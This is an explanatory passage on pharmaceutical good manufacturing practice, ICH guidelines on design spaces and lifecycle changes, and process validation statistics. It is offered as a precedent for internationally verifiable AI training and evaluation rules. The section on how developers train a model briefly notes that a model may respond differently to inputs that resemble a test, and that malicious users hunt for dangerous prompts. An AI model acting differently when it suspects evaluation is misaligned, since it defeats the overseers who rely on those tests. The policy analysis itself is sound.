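# Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Rules as a Precedent for International AI Training Procedures

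## Why drug makers must follow agreed procedures, and the question this raises for AI

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is a set of legally backed rules for how companies must make, control and document medicines. Regulators in dozens of countries share these rules and often rely on one another's factory inspections, while each manufacturer keeps its own recipe. Governments that wanted a common standard for training and testing powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems would also need a way to check foreign companies that guard their methods closely.

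### GMP and drug approval

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the rules under the name "current good manufacturing practice". According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, they require a company to run a quality management system, obtain suitable raw materials, set up robust operating procedures, keep reliable testing laboratories, and detect and investigate deviations (departures from the approved procedure). These are minimum requirements, and each company chooses its own designs, processing methods and tests, provided they are scientifically sound. Companies must also keep their practice "current". Equipment that was top of the line 10 or 20 years ago may be inadequate today, so a factory can fall out of compliance without changing anything.

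GMP is separate from drug approval. Approval determines whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell, based mostly on clinical studies. GMP concerns whether the factory keeps producing the same medicine that patients took in those studies. The two overlap somewhat. FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* explains that the agency assesses the proposed manufacturing process and the facility as part of approval. But a company can still follow GMP while making a drug that doesn't work, or violate it while making one that does.

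Under US law, a drug made in violation of GMP counts as "adulterated" even if there is nothing wrong with it, and an inspector who finds a violation does not have to show that anyone was hurt. FDA can ask a court to seize the drug or to order the company to stop violating the rules, without direct evidence of a defect. It can also bring criminal cases that end in fines or jail. Yet it usually advises patients to keep taking the medicine, because stopping could seriously harm them and the tablets may well meet their specification.

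### The disasters behind the rules

Accounts of the origins of GMP tend to start with two drug disasters, sulfanilamide in 1937 and thalidomide in 1961. Rogers's *Regulatory Innovation and Global Collaboration highlighted at the 2025 ISPE Europe Annual Conference* summarises a conference talk in which Ian Jackson, a British GMP inspector, named both. The disasters are connected to GMP, but less directly than it sounds, because neither was a manufacturing failure.

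Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes what happened when the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid. The firm's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then the firm sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required them to. Inspectors eventually recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, but those six gallons killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. FDA could seize the rest only because the product was misbranded as an "elixir", which implied an alcoholic solution, when it contained no alcohol.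 The firm's owner insisted that "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", and he seems to have been right in the narrow sense that Massengill had made the mixture it intended to make.

The FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law* records that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that new drugs were safe before marketing them. The Act also authorised factory inspections, but it did not give the FDA power to set manufacturing standards.

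A less famous case really was about manufacturing. In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York began selling tablets of sulfathiazole, a related drug, that contained phenobarbital, a sedative. The tablets killed or injured nearly 300 people, according to *Time Line*, FDA's chronology of drug regulation. FDA investigators found that the plant had poor controls in many areas and that the firm had badly mishandled its recall. The agency responded by requiring detailed production controls, first at Winthrop and then at every maker of sulfathiazole, and these became the basis of standards for all medicines. *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) traces modern GMP to this episode.

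General legal authority took another two decades and came in response to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the drug caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. The United States avoided most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, judged the safety data insufficient and refused to approve the drug. But the company had already distributed it to 1,200 American physicians, and 17 infants were born with deformities. Congress then unanimously passed the 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked and wait for FDA's approval before selling it, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency didn't object within 60 days. The law also allowed FDA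 to set good manufacturing practices and required regular factory inspections.

So a scandal over drug safety gave the regulator its powers over drug production, and the popular history has confused these two separate problems ever since. Massengill's recipe was dangerous, which tests on a few animals would have shown but production controls would not. Winthrop's recipe for sulfathiazole was fine, but its tablets did not match the recipe, so animal tests of sulfathiazole would not have helped its customers.

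### Why testing the finished product is not enough

Testing a finished medicine cannot replace regulating how it is made, because testing generally destroys the units tested. Manufacturers therefore test only samples from each batch, which is the quantity of a medicine made in one run of the process and meant to be uniform. The samples must pass release tests before the company can sell the batch. FDA gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million.

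Testing a small sample can easily miss contamination in a batch. Suppose a fraction *p* of the units is contaminated at random, and the test always detects a contaminated unit. The chance that a sample of *n* units contains no contaminated ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, a sample of 20 misses the problem with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. If 0.1% is contaminated, the probability rises to about 98%.

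| Share of batch contaminated | Chance that 20 units miss it | Chance that 100 units miss it | Units needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | about 30,000 |

In a batch of 2 million tablets, a contamination rate of 0.1% means 2,000 contaminated tablets, and a company that tests 100 tablets would release the batch nine times out of ten. The table's assumptions are also optimistic, because real tests miss some contaminated tablets, and contamination that enters during one hour of production will be concentrated in one part of the batch, which a careless sampling plan may leave out.

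Sampling works well against errors that affect a whole batch. If every tablet has half the intended dose, testing the first few will reveal it. But sampling cannot exclude rare faults, and for some products a rare fault is lethal. Injectable medicines have to be sterile, and FDA concedes in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that no one can demonstrate absolute sterility of a lot without destroying every article in it. The chapter *71 STERILITY TESTS* in the US Pharmacopeia, the reference book of American drug standards, likewise states that a satisfactory result means only that no contaminating microorganism was found in the sample examined, under the conditions of the test.

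Both documents therefore rely mainly on process validation for assurance, meaning documented evidence that the process consistently gives a product meeting its specification. If a company can show that its sterilising cycle kills all microbes throughout the load, and that it ran the cycle as specified, it has grounds for confidence that the untested vials are sterile. The United States for a time relied much more on government testing. From the 1940s, FDA itself had to test and certify insulin, penicillin and later all antibiotics. According to FDA, this control of antibiotics ended in 1983, when it was no longer thought necessary.

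### The two international bodies

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), one of the two main international organisations in this field, brings regulators and drug companies together to write shared technical guidelines. It was founded in 1990 and took its present form, a non-profit body under Swiss law, in 2015, according to *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, a page from the international drug industry federation IFPMA. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

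The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which dates from 1995, works to align GMP standards and the quality systems of the national inspectorates that apply them. Its members inspect factories and license drugs; the scheme itself does neither, as Rogers notes. PIC/S (2026) describes the scheme as legally non-binding, unlike the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention of 1970, a treaty under which states recognised each other's inspections.

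### How developers train an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts these weights in stages. During pretraining, the developer runs the network over enormous quantities of text and other data, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. It will continue a request for help with a nerve agent about as readily as a harmless one.

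Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and reward outputs that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to prevent harmful behaviour, for instance by teaching the model to decline certain requests or not to deceive its users. Developers then run evaluations, giving the model questions or tasks and scoring what it does.

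A training run is one execution of a training procedure, and it produces one set of weights. Several parts of a run are typically random, including the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. Running the same procedure with a different seed will produce different weights, which may or may not behave differently in ways that matter.

A training run is much like a drug batch, and an evaluation is much like a release test. Evaluations also have a sampling problem, but it comes from the variety of inputs, since every copy of a finished model has the same weights. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. An evaluator who tries 1,000 such requests at random will see no failure about 90% of the time, but a million users sending one request each will see about 100. AI testers have one advantage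 over drug testers, which is that asking a model a question takes little effort and destroys nothing. Their job is harder in other ways. Malicious users search for the requests that produce dangerous answers, so random testing can understate the risk. A model may also respond differently to an input that resembles a test, whereas a tablet behaves the same in the laboratory as in the patient's cupboard.

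This suggests that an agreement based only on final evaluations would have the same kind of gap that drug regulators found in release testing. It does not prove that governments should regulate how developers train models.

### What a precedent would have to show

Suppose states agreed that every frontier model must go through certain safety training and pass certain tests before wide release. How could they write that requirement so that foreign inspectors could check compliance without being given the developer's methods?

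In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a rule that would cover the testing half of such a duty. Developers would have to test how much their frontier models would widen access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show through further tests that it had done so, before large-scale deployment. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to hold back their own AI development unless they can trust that others are doing the same, since a country that held back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. They also want any checks on compliance to protect models, data and code from theft.

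For GMP to serve as a precedent for AI training, experience with it in drug manufacturing would have to show that such rules can be written, that following them gives the intended result, and that inspectors can check compliance across borders. Each of these points would also have to hold for AI.

The rules need to take the form of a procedure specification, which states what a process must do and show precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether a company followed it. The specification has to leave out the recipe without becoming so loose that any process satisfies it. FDA notes that in 1952 the Supreme Court found the factory inspection provision of the 1938 Act too vague to enforce as criminal law, and Congress had to clarify it the following year. A rule that required "adequate safety training" for AI would risk the same problem.

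Companies can obey rules that fail to keep people safe. Massengill's customers died from a drug that the law did not require the company to test for safety. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that their methods do not establish whether rules work. Even if inspectors can prove that a model scores below some threshold on a risk evaluation, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the threshold addresses the danger. Drug regulators can rely on clinical studies to link a particular product to its effects on patients, so GMP only has to keep the product the same. An AI agreement would need a similar link between the prescribed training and the model's behaviour, and that link would have to hold from one training run to the next.

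Cross-border checking looks at first sight like the most encouraging part of the medicine precedent, but it is also where the comparison with AI needs the most care. Drug companies keep their recipes secret from competitors but not from inspectors, who can read the production records and, as Rogers reports, share findings with other PIC/S authorities under confidentiality agreements. This works among regulators who broadly trust one another and are usually looking for a careless or dishonest company. Baker and colleagues set a much harder standard for AI, which is that verification should hold up even against a state determined to conceal its violations. The inspectors may also come from a country that wants the model.

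## How the ICH guidelines specify a process without giving the recipe

The ICH guidelines on developing and managing a manufacturing process set out what a company should find out about its own process and what it should show the regulator. They contain almost no numbers that a manufacturer has to follow, and they don't specify how hot to run a dryer or how long to mix a powder. The company proposes the numbers for its product, and the regulator approves or rejects them.

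Five guidelines cover this ground. An R in brackets marks a revision.

| Guideline | Subject | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Q8(R2) | Developing a product and its manufacturing process | 2009 |
| Q9(R1) | Managing risks to quality | 2023 |
| Q10 | The company's quality system | 2008 |
| Q11 | Developing and making the active ingredient | 2012 |
| Q12 | Changes after approval | 2019 |

### From the patient to the machine settings

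Q8 is based on quality by design, which means using an understanding of the process to build quality in, rather than relying on tests of the finished product. The American edition, FDA's *Q8(R2) Pharmaceutical Development* (2009), states that "quality cannot be tested into products".

The company first writes a quality target product profile, a summary of the intended medicine that covers how patients will take it, the dose, how the drug leaves the tablet and enters the body, and how stable the product must be. From this the company derives the critical quality attributes, the measurable properties that must stay within limits for the medicine to be safe and effective. For a tablet these usually include purity, strength, stability and how the drug dissolves. They also include sterility for an injection and adhesion for a skin patch.

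Next, the company looks for anything in the ingredients or the factory that could push one of these attributes outside its limits. Q8 illustrates this with a fishbone diagram for a tablet, whose branches include the air flow in the dryer, the speed of the tablet press, the particle size of the drug and the training of the operators. The staff can't study everything on such a list in depth, so they rank the entries by how likely each problem is, how much harm it would do and how easily someone would notice it. This ranking is one tool of quality risk management, the subject of Q9.

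The company then runs experiments on the entries near the top. The traditional method is to change one setting at a time. In a designed experiment, the company changes several settings together according to a statistical plan, which also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Q8 gives the example of drying granules before pressing them into tablets. The dryer's temperature and the granules' initial moisture both affect how much of an unwanted breakdown product forms, and they interact, so the effect of temperature depends on how wet the granules were. Particle size doesn't interact with either. A company that tested temperatures only on fairly dry granules could badly misjudge the effect of those temperatures on wet ones.

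A critical process parameter is a setting whose variation affects a critical quality attribute, and the company should monitor or control it. Regulators have had trouble agreeing on what "critical" means. After training workshops, an ICH working group wrote clarifications, which FDA issued as the *Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers Appendix* (2012). According to the appendix, whether an attribute is critical depends mainly on how badly patients could be harmed, so sterility stays critical however well the company controls it. A process parameter, however, can become less critical as the company gets better at managing the risk.

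Christine Moore, then acting director of the FDA office that assessed the quality of new drugs, described a stricter reading in a talk transcribed in QbDWorks' *QbD Success and Challenges*. She said FDA and its European counterpart had agreed to judge a parameter by the effect it could have, regardless of the company's controls. She also said FDA at first let companies use any terms they explained, but changed its position when the variety began to confuse its own staff.

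### Why separate limits are not enough

A manufacturer can use the results of the experiments to define a design space, the approved combinations of inputs and settings. Adjusting the process within this space does not count as a change, but the manufacturer normally has to go back to the regulator if it wants to leave it.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the combinations matter. Suppose a tablet must release at least 80% of its drug within a set time. Two settings affect this: how long the company mixes in the lubricant (*x*) and how hard the press squeezes the tablet (*y*). Each runs from 0, the gentlest setting, to 2, the harshest. Experiments show that the percentage released, *D*, is

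*D* = 90 − 2*x* − 3*y* − 2*xy*

The last term is the interaction. It means that each setting does more damage when the other is high.

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 0 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| *y* = 1 | 87 | 83 | 79 (fails) |
| *y* = 2 | 84 | 78 (fails) | 72 (fails) |

A company that changes one setting at a time, starting with both at their gentlest, sees only the top row and the left-hand column. It finds 86 with *x* at its maximum and 84 with *y* at its maximum, and both pass. If it assumes that the two effects add up, it will expect 90 − 4 − 6 = 80 with both settings at their maximum and conclude that the tablet still passes. The true figure is 72, because the interaction takes away another 8 points. A specification that let *x* and *y* each range freely from 0 to 2 would therefore permit a failing tablet, even though the company's measurements were all correct.

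The design space consists of the combinations for which *D* is at least 80, or equivalently

*y* ≤ (10 − 2*x*) / (3 + 2*x*)

with neither setting above 2. When *x* is 1, *y* can go up to 1.6. When *x* is 2, *y* can only go up to about 0.86. This region covers about 78% of the square that the two separate ranges would allow, so more than a fifth of the square consists of settings that fail.

Operators may prefer a simpler rule, and FDA leaves that choice to the company. The company could limit *x* to 1.6 and *y* to 1, which gives 80.6 in the worst case, but it would lose about half of the acceptable region. Q8 contains a similar example, also with an 80% threshold, in which the full, curved design space lets the second parameter go as high as 1.5 when the first is at 46, while the simpler, rectangular version never lets it exceed 1.1.

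ICH calls the separate limits "proven acceptable ranges" and defines each one as holding while the other parameters stay constant. The company in the example could therefore move either setting alone from its normal value, but it would have no evidence that it could move both at once. FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026) confirms that a set of these ranges is not a design space, though regulators still accept them. A company can use ranges for some parts of its process and a design space for others.

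A design space can also set limits that change over the course of a process. Q8 shows one for a dryer, with an upper and a lower limit on the moisture of the granules at each hour. Too many impurities form if the granules stay too wet for too long, and the particles wear away if they dry too quickly. The target is 1–2% moisture at the end, but a batch can reach that target even if it went outside the limits earlier.

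All of this depends on the quality of the experiments. A company can develop a design space on small equipment if it justifies applying the results to full-scale production. It doesn't have to find the point at which the process fails. It also doesn't have to make full-scale batches at the outer limits of the design space during process validation, as long as it explored the space sufficiently during development. So the regulator may approve settings that the factory has never tried, based on a model fitted to smaller batches.

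### Keeping the process inside its limits

Every product also needs a control strategy, a planned set of controls that keeps the process and the product as intended. It can include checks on raw materials, limits on machine settings, measurements during production and tests of the finished medicine. Q8 encourages companies that understand their process well to move the checks earlier. For example, a company can measure the weight and composition of tablets as they come off the press and use these results in place of the usual laboratory tests on a sample. ICH calls this real-time release testing. It generally involves many more measurements than traditional sampling, so it helps catch rare faults that a small sample misses.

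According to FDA, if a company uses this method and the real-time results fail, it must investigate and may not substitute an end-product test. Otherwise it could choose whichever test the batch passed.

Q10 covers the organisation around the process: how the company trains people, investigates deviations, decides on changes and audits itself. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) explains that a company must demonstrate this quality system at the factory, through its documents, its training and its performance against indicators it set in advance, but doesn't need to describe it in its application. Inspectors can check process settings against a design space, but they have to rely a good deal on their own judgement to assess things like whether managers take deviations seriously.

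### Agreeing in advance which changes need permission

Factories change as suppliers close, machines wear out and better tests become available. If a company needed permission to change any detail in its application, it would have good reason not to improve a mediocre process.

ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12* (2019) divides the information in an application into two kinds. It defines established conditions as legally binding information considered necessary to assure product quality. A company that changes one must tell the regulator. Everything else is supportive information, which the company can change under its own quality system, though inspectors may check those changes later.

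A company needs the regulator's approval before making a high-risk change to an established condition. For moderate and low-risk changes, it only has to notify the regulator, sometimes after the fact. The company proposes and justifies a category for each condition, and the regulator decides.

The less a company knows about its process, the more established conditions it will have. FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Annexes* (2021) illustrates this with an imaginary company that blends powders for a tablet.

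| | Company has studied the process little | Company has studied it thoroughly | Company also measures the blend as it mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of the drug | 20–50 micrometres; wider range needs approval | 5–200 micrometres; wider range needs notification | 5–200 micrometres; wider range needs notification |
| Blending speed | 20 turns a minute; change needs notification | 10–20 turns a minute; going outside needs notification | Normally 15 turns a minute; free to change |
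| Blending time | 20 minutes; change needs notification | 15–25 minutes; going outside needs notification | Normally 20 minutes; free to change |
| Evenness of the blend | Laboratory test | No test | Continuous infrared measurement; changing the method needs approval |

The company in the right-hand column can run the blender however it likes, because it controls the result directly. But it now relies on the measuring instrument instead of the blending speed and time, so it needs approval to change the measurement method. Some obligations stay the same however well a company understands its process. In a second example, a company that grows cells to make an antibody needs prior approval for any change to its test for microbial contamination, because contamination at that stage would be so serious.

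Q12 also lets a company and its regulator agree on a change in advance. The company submits a protocol that describes the change, the tests it will run and the results that would count as success. Once the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the tests. If the results meet the criteria, it can make the change with less paperwork or a shorter wait than usual; otherwise, it must follow the ordinary procedure. ICH excludes any change that would need new clinical data on safety or efficacy, and a company must stop and reconsider if new information shows that the risk is higher than it thought. FDA has since adopted a similar procedure for machine-learning software.

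### Who decides what

The guidelines set out the questions, the company answers them for its own product, and the regulator decides whether the answers are good enough. Two companies that make the same medicine may therefore have quite different specifications. Even a single company may use different control strategies for one product at different sites, because of the equipment or, as the FDA appendix notes, confidentiality.

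Inspectors get the precise limits they need from the approved application, such as a design space of 10–20 turns a minute for 15–25 minutes. An instruction to identify the critical process parameters would be too vague to enforce against a factory. The weakness is that the company proposes these limits and knows far more about the process than the regulator does. It chooses which parameters to study, and Q8 only asks it to point out those it never varied and explain what it included in the design space.

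The officials who assess the application see the recipe, as do inspectors at the factory. ICH warns that companies must not use Q12 as a reason to describe their manufacturing process in less detail, even though only some of those details are binding. In the United States, Moore explained, a company can meet part of this requirement by submitting its master production record, the full set of instructions for making a batch. Regulators keep such details confidential and publish only summaries of their assessments.

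### How ICH agrees a guideline

ICH writes its guidelines in five steps:

1. An expert working group from regulators and industry drafts a text.
2. Once the experts agree on it, ICH sends the draft to the regulators, who put it out for consultation in their own regions.
3. The regulators collect the comments, and the group revises the text.
4. The regulatory members adopt the final version.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

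Industry therefore helps write the text but doesn't vote on its adoption. ICH's *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* (2025), a draft of a new format for the quality part of applications, reached the consultation stage in May 2025.

The process is slow. Work on Q12 began in 2014. The draft went out for consultation in November 2017, the regulators adopted the final text in November 2019, and FDA issued its edition in May 2021. ICH completed a modest update to the questions and answers on Q8, Q9 and Q10 in October 2024, but FDA didn't publish it until May 2026.

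A finished guideline has no legal force. FDA prints a notice in its editions explaining that "should" means a recommendation, and that a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. The company is bound by the law and its own approved application. It may ignore ICH's advice on how to choose its numbers, but once the regulator has approved those numbers, the company has to keep to them.

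A guideline can conflict with national law, as parts of Q12 did. According to PharmTech's *ICH Q12 Guidelines Spark Controversies*, the European Commission discovered late in the drafting that the EU could not implement parts of the text without new legislation. At the Commission's insistence, the drafters added a warning to the introduction that some of the concepts didn't fit the law in certain regions. *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management*, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, offers another explanation, that some regions worried about losing the fees companies pay when they apply to make changes. Both may be true, and the legal problem was certainly real. The final version of Q12 makes the flexibility subject to each region's legal framework and encourages regulators to publish how they are implementing it.

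A few months later, the European Commission's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020) explained the consequences. Much of Q12 matched existing EU practice, and some of it had come from EU law. But companies could not use Q12's new methods for choosing established conditions and the category of future changes, and the EU could not recognise the summary document in which a company lists them. The Commission added that the law always takes precedence over scientific guidelines.

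The EU has since revised its regulation on changes to medicines. The revised regulation has applied since January 2025 and the detailed guidelines since 15 January 2026, according to *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework* from HMA, the network of European national regulators. Companies can now submit the summary document voluntarily, but EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026) states that the EU's own categories still determine how they must report a change, regardless of what the document contains. So more than six years after the EU helped to adopt Q12, companies there still can't use the document to negotiate a lighter category, which was much of its purpose.

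The United States accepted Q12 more readily, but FDA's detailed advice on how to apply it, *ICH Q12* (2021), was still a draft as of April 2026.

### How much companies use the flexibility

Under Q8 and Q12, a company that shows it understands its process may change more of it without asking regulators first. Most companies have not used this option. In her talk, given before March 2014, Moore said that most innovative drug companies had adopted the scientific side of quality by design because it improved their products and lowered their costs. But they did the experiments without then claiming a design space, and FDA saw only "limited use of regulatory flexibility" in their applications.

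The best figures for Europe come from *Implementation of Quality by Design (QbD) Principles in Regulatory Dossiers* (ter Horst, Turimella and colleagues, 2021), which draws on EMA's public assessment reports for all 494 medicines approved between 2014 and 2019. Of these, 271 had gone through a full application, and 104 of the 271 (38%) had used quality by design throughout, with no clear rise over the period. Among those 104, the share that claimed a design space rose from 6% in 2016 to 35% in 2018. This was an increase from about one product to about seven, in a year when the EU approved 54 full applications. In Japan, the average between 2009 and 2018 was 2%.

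Quality by design itself looks much more popular in Japan. Nakayama, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Established Conditions and Use of Quality by Design Principles*, found elements of it in 4% of new drugs approved there in 2009 and 76% in 2023. The measure is generous, because they counted any product whose review report used terms such as "critical quality attributes" or "control strategy". Under Q8, every applicant should include these, even one that takes the minimal approach. The increase still suggests that the vocabulary has spread, and probably some of the practice too.

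Nakayama and colleagues also surveyed member companies of the Japanese industry association about established conditions, and 60 of the 66 replied. The figures cover new drug applications from November 2019 to April 2024.

| Region | New drug applications | With established conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| European Union | 107 | 3 (3%) |
| Japan | 191 | 64 (34%) |

The survey also counted 81 American applications without established conditions, so the American figures don't quite add up, but the error is too small to matter. All three European cases came from one company. Japan's higher share probably comes from an earlier requirement and has little to do with enthusiasm for Q12. Since 2005, Japanese applicants have had to mark in the application how they would report future changes to each item, so established conditions resembled something they already did.

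FDA's count is also small. *ICH Q12*, a slide presentation by FDA official Mahesh Ramanadham, reports that the agency had received 25 submissions that used established conditions up to September 2023, of which 6 were new applications and 19 were requests to amend existing approvals. It had approved 14 of the 25. None came from a maker of ordinary generic drugs. FDA had not refused any application because of Q12, but some companies withdrew their proposals when the agency asked for clarification.

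In the survey, the most common reason companies gave for not using established conditions was that nobody required them to. Others couldn't see the benefit or feared that an unfamiliar concept would delay approval. A delay to a new drug costs a company sales from the first day, whereas the benefits of easier changes come years later. A company that sells worldwide also gains little from being free to make a change in one country if other countries still have to approve it. By December 2024, only three countries had fully implemented Q12, according to Nakayama and colleagues.

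Companies can decline the design space and the lighter reporting, but they still have to identify the critical quality attributes, choose a suitable process and define a control strategy. The low uptake therefore points to a weak incentive to learn more than the minimum, not to a failure of the basic specification.

Firms that have tried Q12 seem fairly satisfied. Most got reduced oversight of future changes, according to the Pink Sheet trade press report *How Firms Are Using ICH Q12 Guideline To Reduce US FDA Oversight*. Its leading example is Sandoz, a maker of generic and biological medicines, which cut the number of established conditions in one application by 19%.

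## How a drug process is validated, and how much batches still vary

Once a company has specified its process, US law requires it to show that the process works, batch after batch, in the factory that will make the drug. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which replaced a 1987 version, recommends how to do this and treats validation as work that continues for as long as the company makes the drug.

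### The three stages

Stage 1 is process design. The company runs laboratory and pilot-plant experiments, including those that support a design space, and decides how to control the process. Early experiments don't have to follow GMP, but the company should record why it made each decision. FDA accepts that the company generally doesn't know yet how much the ingredients, operators and factory conditions will vary in commercial production.

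Stage 2 is process qualification. The company first checks that the equipment matches its design and can hold its settings under a realistic load for as long as production requires. It then makes full-scale batches with its usual staff and materials. A written protocol sets out the settings, samples, tests and pass criteria in advance, and the company takes more samples than in routine production. It may not leave out unfavorable results without a documented scientific reason.

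The company normally has to finish stage 2 before it sells anything, although it can then sell the batches it made during that stage. FDA allows rare exceptions for drugs with few patients, radioactive drugs that decay quickly, and medicines in short supply. In those cases, a company may release each batch that meets its criteria before stage 2 is finished.

Stage 3, continued verification, lasts for the rest of the product's life. The company collects data from every part of production, looks for trends and investigates deviations. FDA recommends that someone trained in statistics design this programme, so that staff neither overreact to single results nor miss a real change. The heavier sampling from stage 2 continues until the company has enough data to estimate how much the process varies. FDA warns that sources of variation not detected during development are likely to appear in production.

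The European counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), a chapter of the GMP guide that the EU shares with PIC/S. It follows the same life cycle, but it lets companies that used quality by design monitor each batch closely during production instead of validating with a fixed set of batches. Companies can no longer validate a process retrospectively from old production records.

Inspectors also have newer advice in PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), in force since 1 October 2026. PIC/S wants validation batches to include the variation the factory will normally face, such as different lots of the active ingredient, alternative machines, night shifts and changes in humidity. Three batches made in one week from a single lot would reveal little about this variation. Tests of a factory's water system should normally run for a full year, because the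 mains supply changes with the seasons.

Annex 15, which is under revision, is currently optional for companies that make only active ingredients. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) proposes to make it mandatory for them, after investigators traced impurities in a group of blood-pressure drugs partly to manufacturers that didn't understand their own processes well enough. A draft is due for consultation in December 2026, and the final text is due in April 2028.

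### Measuring how well a process stays within its limits

A process can pass every test and still run close to failure. The usual measure of the margin is the capability index, Cpk, which compares the distance from the average result to the nearer limit with the normal spread of results:

Cpk = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a tablet must contain between 95% and 105% of the labelled dose, and that results average 100.5 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The upper limit is 4.5 away and the lower limit 5.5 away, so

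Cpk = min(4.5, 5.5) / (3 × 1.2) = 4.5 / 3.6 = 1.25

If the results follow a normal distribution, about 1 in 11,000 will fall outside the limits. A common industrial target for Cpk is 1.33, so this process falls slightly short. If the average drifts up to 102 and the spread stays the same, Cpk drops to 0.83 and about 1 result in 160 will fail. Most results would still pass, so a company that recorded only passes and failures could take a long time to notice the drift.

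PIC/S recommends that companies use Cpk wherever possible in their regular reports, along with Ppk, a similar index that uses the σ of all the results over a long period. It also suggests a minimum Cpk as a criterion for the initial validation, but leaves companies to choose and justify the figure.

Cpk is only as reliable as the estimate of σ, which is very imprecise when it comes from a few batches. If the 1.2 in the example were the standard deviation of three batch results, the 95% confidence interval for σ would run from about 0.6 to 7.5. Even if the average were known exactly, Cpk could be anywhere from 0.2 (very poor) to 2.4 (excellent). With 30 batches, the range for Cpk narrows to between 0.9 and 1.6.

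### What three successful batches prove

Three is nevertheless the traditional number of batches. The European Commission requires each manufacturer to justify how many it makes, but says a minimum of three in a row is "generally considered acceptable". PIC/S now describes this wording as transitory and asks for a scientific justification, with more batches where the product varies more or the risk is higher. FDA has no minimum. In its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations*, it rejects the three-batch formula as too simplistic and admits that the idea spread partly because of language in its own past guidance.

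On statistics alone, three successful batches are very weak evidence that a process is reliable. Three batches in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is now the chance that a batch fails, by the same formula as for sampled tablets. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.63, so at 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a process that fails up to 63% of the time.

| Successful batches, with no failures | Highest failure rate compatible with this at 95% confidence |
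|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A true failure rate of 63% would be surprising, but a process with a more believable failure rate of one batch in five will still pass a three-batch validation about half the time.

The result would mean even less if a company could keep trying until it got three good batches in a row. A process that fails half the time would produce three in a row after 14 batches on average. PIC/S therefore expects the validation report to list every batch made during validation, including any the company abandoned or rejected.

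Regulators accept so few batches because they don't treat the batches as the main evidence. FDA emphasizes both the manufacturer's design and development studies and reproducibility at full scale. If the company already knows which settings matter and how much, the full-scale batches only have to confirm that the process works in the factory as the company expected from its experiments.

One rough way to account for the earlier knowledge is to count it as batches. Suppose the development work deserved as much weight as 56 successful full-scale batches. Three more successes would make 59, and the highest failure rate compatible with the results would fall from 63%, for three batches alone, to 5%. But the figure of 56 is a judgement about how well small-scale experiments predict full-scale production, and the three batches can do little to test it. FDA advises companies to understand how far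 their models represent the commercial process, but it has no formula for converting laboratory results into batches.

Continued monitoring reduces much of the remaining risk. A process that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing its three validation batches, but only a 4% chance of getting through the next 30 without a failure. Monitoring works only for failures that somebody can detect, and the company may have sold some of the batches by the time it finds one. An AI developer that runs a training procedure once at full scale would be in the first row of the table, and would have to rely even more heavily on smaller experiments beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

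### An inhaler that failed a comparison with itself

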